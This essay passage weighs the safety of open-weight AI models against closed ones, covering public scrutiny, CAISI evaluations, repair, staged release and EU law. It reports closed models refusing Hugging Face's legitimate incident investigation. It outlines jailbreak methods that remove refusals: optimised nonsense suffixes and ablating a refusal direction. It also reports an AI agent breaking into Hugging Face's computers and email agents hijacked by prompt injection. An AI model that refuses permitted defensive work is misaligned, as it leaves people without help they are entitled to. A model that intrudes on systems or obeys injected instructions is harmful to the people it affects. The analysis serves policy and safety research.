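Zuckerberg writes only a few sentences about scrutiny in the essay, repeating that open source systems have proved more secure because more people can find their vulnerabilities and users can easily upgrade. Most of the essay is about power. He writes that if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same is true of hacking, because if everyone had AI, it would help to secure every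 system. He said in an Axios interview that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, had combined the two arguments earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He hoped that broad participation would bring more kinds of expertise to the work of countering threats, as it had in computer security. But his main fear was that licensing would leave a few companies with the full models and everyone else with a restricted service. He also conceded that an open model "can still never provide the same safety guarantees" as an identical closed one, because anybody can retrain it for any purpose.

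Even if the argument about power is right, we can't tell from it whether any particular model is safe. A hundred companies could compete on equal terms and all sell models that help people make poisons, while a monopolist could publish its weights for anyone to examine. The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg was redefining AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question was whether people could control the systems at all.

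Zuckerberg's example of hacking also depends on how fast defenders can act. By November 2026, open source projects had fixed only 629 of the 5,087 faults that Anthropic had reported to them, so a tool that finds faults for everyone may help attackers first. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI told TIME that the problem is worse in biology, where a virus can kill within days and a treatment can take years to deploy. Zuckerberg's answer is to control dangerous materials rather than knowledge, and to speed up the approval of new medicines.

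Zuckerberg also makes an argument about scrutiny that doesn't require open weights. He writes that people won't hand their private affairs to an AI agent they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, their makers must have solved the problem of aligning them with each user. But a user's satisfaction is poor evidence about what an agent does to other people. For example, Volkswagen's customers had few complaints about their cars, whose exhaust mostly affected other people.

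All of these advocates want safeguards beyond public scrutiny. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models to review, although he opposes any policy that would delay American releases by even a month. He has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and check each release against them. Howard favours rules for high-risk uses and for disclosure. Thinking Machines, an American company that released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026, considers it unsafe to release weights indiscriminately. When Nvidia launched an alliance for open AI that July, it called for openness with safeguards, "rigorous evaluation and rapid remediation", according to Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026).

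### What people have found in open models

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits open weights with three discoveries about why chatbots refuse dangerous requests and how easily they can stop refusing.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found a fault in open models that also affected some closed ones. They added a string of meaningless text to a forbidden request and used the open models' weights to calculate which changes to the string would make a helpful answer more likely. After many rounds of changes, the models often complied. The same strings also worked on some closed chatbots, including ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

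In 2024 Arditi and colleagues compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and took the average difference as a single direction. When they removed this direction from the activations, the model largely stopped refusing, and when they added it, the model refused even harmless requests. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If something gets a model to start its answer without refusing, the model will often go on to comply.

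The researchers made these discoveries by calculating with the weights or altering what happened inside the model, and then checking their conclusions against its answers. Nobody found the weaknesses by reading the weights and noticing something suspicious. Many models share these weaknesses because developers train them in similar ways. Finding a backdoor that one developer has hidden in one model is a different task.

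Government testers have relied even more on behaviour. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai three weeks after its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and roughly matched an OpenAI model from six months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of two recent Claude models, but it did significantly worse than an older Claude on a programming test that CAISI had kept private.

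CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component, in which the testers didn't say that they meant harm.

CAISI had downloaded the weights, but all these findings came from giving the model tasks and questions. Having its own copy still helped, because CAISI could run the model on its own servers, where Z.ai couldn't give the testers a different version from the one the public got. To test American closed models, CAISI had to send its questions to the companies' services. The companies switched off some safeguards so that CAISI could measure what the models could do, a kind of access the public can't get.

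The testers can even finish before the weights are public. Moonshot, another Chinese company, launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did nothing to prevent this.

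| Finding | How the testers made it | Did they need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless text can defeat a refusal | Calculated the text from the weights, then tried it on chatbots | Yes, to find it, but not to confirm it |
| One direction largely controls refusal | Changed the activations and watched the answers | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 helps to build attacks | Gave it tasks | No, but their own copy ruled out a substitution |
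| Kimi K3 can break into a small network | Gave it tasks | No |

So openness clearly helps research, and independent researchers could hardly have made the first two discoveries without it. A company could make the same discoveries about its own closed model, but it would have less reason to publish them. A regulator's most urgent question would be what a new model can do in the wrong hands, and most of the answers so far have come from behavioural tests. CAISI warns that even these tests underestimate the danger of an open model, because it tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, and anyone running their own copy can remove them.

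Publication also comes too late to prevent some harms, because developers use their models before they release them, when the public can't yet examine the weights. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI said that a combination of its models was responsible, including one it hadn't yet released (Fortune, 2026). Howard had argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, but that argument doesn't account for developers' own use before release.

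### What happens after someone finds a fault

A model is harder to repair than a program, and some of its users may not want the repair.

Suppose a researcher finds that an open-weight model will give detailed help with making a nerve agent. Its developer can try to train it to refuse, using more examples of refusals, or to forget the chemistry. Zingg and colleagues consider both methods unreliable and think that a robust repair would probably mean training the model again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have reversed the effects of the best forgetting methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even if the model has forgotten the chemistry, a user can supply it by pasting a chemistry text into the prompt.

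The company behind a closed model can also put a filter between the model and its users. The developer of an open model can supply a filter, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

Even if the developer manages to train a safer version, the old one stays in circulation. If 1,000 people run a program with a vulnerability and 950 install the fix, it protects 95 percent of the people at risk. But suppose 1,000 people run the faulty model and ten of them want to make a weapon. If those ten keep the old version, the safer one doesn't stop them, even if 950 others install it. The ten don't need any skill to get around the model's safeguards, because a single expert can remove them and upload the result for everyone else.

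Other faults in models harm the user. For example, an agent that reads its owner's email may forward private files because a stranger hid an instruction to do so in a message. The owner has every reason to install a better version, as with ordinary software. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for this weakness and found that none of the publicly known attacks worked, though attacks that CAISI developed specially sometimes did. Although models are harder to repair, the comparison with open source software holds up fairly well for faults that harm the user, but not when the danger comes from the user.

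Many users of open models run a fine-tuned version rather than the original, so a repair to the original reaches them only if whoever fine-tuned their version repeats the work. Tse and colleagues also note that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the training examples are harmless and nobody intends to weaken them.

So the most reliable repairs to an open model are those its developer makes before release. The most promising is to remove dangerous material from the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained this way resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models corrected afterwards, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt, and researchers don't yet know exactly which documents produce which abilities. Thinking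 Machines adds that a model that reasons well enough might infer what the developer removed.

### Closed models fail too

A company can repair a closed model for all its users at once by changing the copy on its servers. It can also watch for abuse and ban customers. Supporters of open models reply that this control is less reliable than it sounds and can also do harm.

Hugging Face's experience supports them. Its staff first used Anthropic's closed models to investigate the break-in, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards flagged it as an attack. The team then switched to an open model from Z.ai. Zuckerberg cites the episode in his essay, and it is a good example of a safeguard hindering a defender. It isn't an example of public scrutiny, though, because nobody at Hugging Face had to inspect Z.ai's weights to benefit from having them.

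Closed models can also leak. In his 2024 letter Zuckerberg wrote that most technology companies were far from secure enough to stop China stealing their weights, so keeping them secret would mainly deprive small companies and universities. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was "to just give it to them for free." If thieves are sure to get the weights, secrecy won't protect anyone from those thieves, but it may still keep the weights from the far larger number of people who couldn't steal them.

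A company can change or withdraw a closed model without asking its customers. A hospital that has tested a closed model on its own records may find a month later that the model behaves differently. If the hospital downloads an open model instead, it can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes. But a dangerous open model cannot be recalled, because everyone who has downloaded it can keep their copy too.

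However, publishing weights can't be undone, while a company that keeps them secret can still publish them later. That is a reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, although waiting also has drawbacks for people like Hugging Face's investigators.

### Letting auditors see the weights in private

An outside auditor can examine a closed model's weights without the company publishing them. Casper and colleagues argued for such access in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They wrote that an auditor who can only send prompts may miss failures that an auditor with the weights could find by calculating attacks, studying the activations or fine-tuning the model. They also wanted auditors to see the training data, the code, the documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Auditors could work through a restricted connection or in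 a secure room, as NASA's engineers and the inspectors of Huawei's equipment did.

An auditor with this kind of access would know more about a closed model than the public knows about most open-weight models, whose developers usually keep the training data secret. When auditors searched for the objective that Anthropic's researchers had hidden in a model, the three teams that found it had both the training data and the weights.

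In practice, companies have given outsiders partial access. Thinking Machines let four organisations test Inkling before its release, each for a different kind of danger. Such tests focus on a model's behaviour, which is often enough. But if auditors' methods for studying weights improve, companies that have only allowed behavioural tests may be reluctant to grant more access.

Confidential audits require the public to trust the auditor, and the auditor may have to trust the company, as NASA did when it accepted Toyota's description of a memory chip. The company may also fail to act on what the auditor finds. Private reviewers of the Swiss voting system found its worst flaw two years before outsiders did, and the maker still didn't fix it properly. An auditor therefore needs the power to publish its findings or stop a release, because otherwise a company can ignore the findings.

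### Opening a model in stages

Some developers now release a model in stages. Z.ai gave its next model, GLM-5.3, to selected security companies first, then offered it as an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Thinking Machines describes a further stage in which customers can fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. Customers get much of what they would want from open weights, and the company can still monitor their use and end their access.

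Tse and colleagues, who work for Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, propose sorting models into three risk zones. A developer may publish the weights of a model in the green zone, where the risk is acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards. A model in the yellow zone gets a restricted or gradual release, and the developer suspends the release of a model in the red zone. They also recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't monitor an open model or switch it off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

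A problem with all these plans is that the developer usually decides which zone its model is in. Thinking Machines admits it hasn't worked out what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage. Z.ai competes with companies that may publish a similar model first.

Developers also tend to measure a new model against those already available. Thinking Machines published Inkling after concluding that it added no material risk beyond that of existing open models, even when the company trained the refusals out of it. This is reasonable for one release, because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous one. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. If every new model added 5 percent to the risk and every developer considered that too little to matter, the risk would more than double after 15 releases. Tse and colleagues warn of this effect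 and suggest that developers regularly review the total risk.

### Duties for the websites that host models

Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls who gets them, but most people download them from a few websites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. These sites could check the identity of people who download the most capable models, and could find and remove versions without safeguards. Companies that rent out computers could run similar checks. The largest models need so much hardware that few people can run them at home, so those companies have more influence over the most dangerous models than over small ones.

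Tse and colleagues regard the websites that host models as one of the main remaining means of control, but a limited one. People who upload an altered model often leave out the original's restrictions on use. Developers can put a hidden mark in the weights to show where a copy came from, but a determined person can remove it. Deleting a model from a website doesn't remove the thousands of copies that people have already downloaded. These measures slow misuse and make it easier to trace, but they depend on someone being responsible for checking.

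### What European law does with openness

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed attempt to write different rules for open and closed models. It requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that bar companies with a large number of users, as Llama's did.

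This treats openness as a substitute for documentation, which is only partly sensible. A company that builds on an open model can learn a lot by running it. But the documentation for the authorities also covers how the developer trained and tested the model, which nobody can work out from the weights. The legislators saw this problem with training data, so they kept the duty to publish a summary of it. The Act's preamble explains that an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data.

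The exemption ends with the most capable models, those that the Act describes as having systemic risk. As adopted, the Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each word fragment in the data, so a model with 100 billion weights crosses the line after about 17 trillion fragments:

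6 × 10^11 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25

Makers of open and closed models above the line have the same duties. They must test their models, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. Tse and colleagues also point out that someone who alters a model enough to significantly change its abilities or risks can become its legal provider and take on duties too. These duties are hard to enforce against someone who anonymously uploads a version without safeguards.

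Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask for access to it, including the source code. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would work for a closed model, but the developer of an open one could only take down its own copy, so the threat of a fine has to influence the developer before the release.

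The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, treats open source differently. (Cars and medical devices have their own rules, so the Act wouldn't apply to Volkswagen's engines or the infusion pump.) Volunteers who publish code without any commercial purpose have no duties under it. Foundations and similar bodies that support open source projects have light duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with the authorities, who can't fine them. Companies that put the code into products they sell have the main responsibility. A company that builds curl into a router must check the code, fix vulnerabilities for as long as it supports the router, and tell curl's maintainers about any it finds. Most of these duties begin in December 2027, but the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting began in September 2026.

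This addresses the part of Moglen's argument that has worked least well in practice. The public may find a fault, but a company with paying customers has to make sure it gets fixed. The law gives no one an equivalent duty to repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it is hard to see how anyone could fulfil it.

The Cyber Resilience Act lets openness replace an inspection in one case. The makers of certain important products, such as firewalls, normally have to pay an independent assessor to check the products before sale. If the product is open source and its maker publishes the technical documentation, the maker may assess it instead. This is close to the bargain Moglen proposed, but the authorities can still examine the product later, order its recall and fine the company that sold it.
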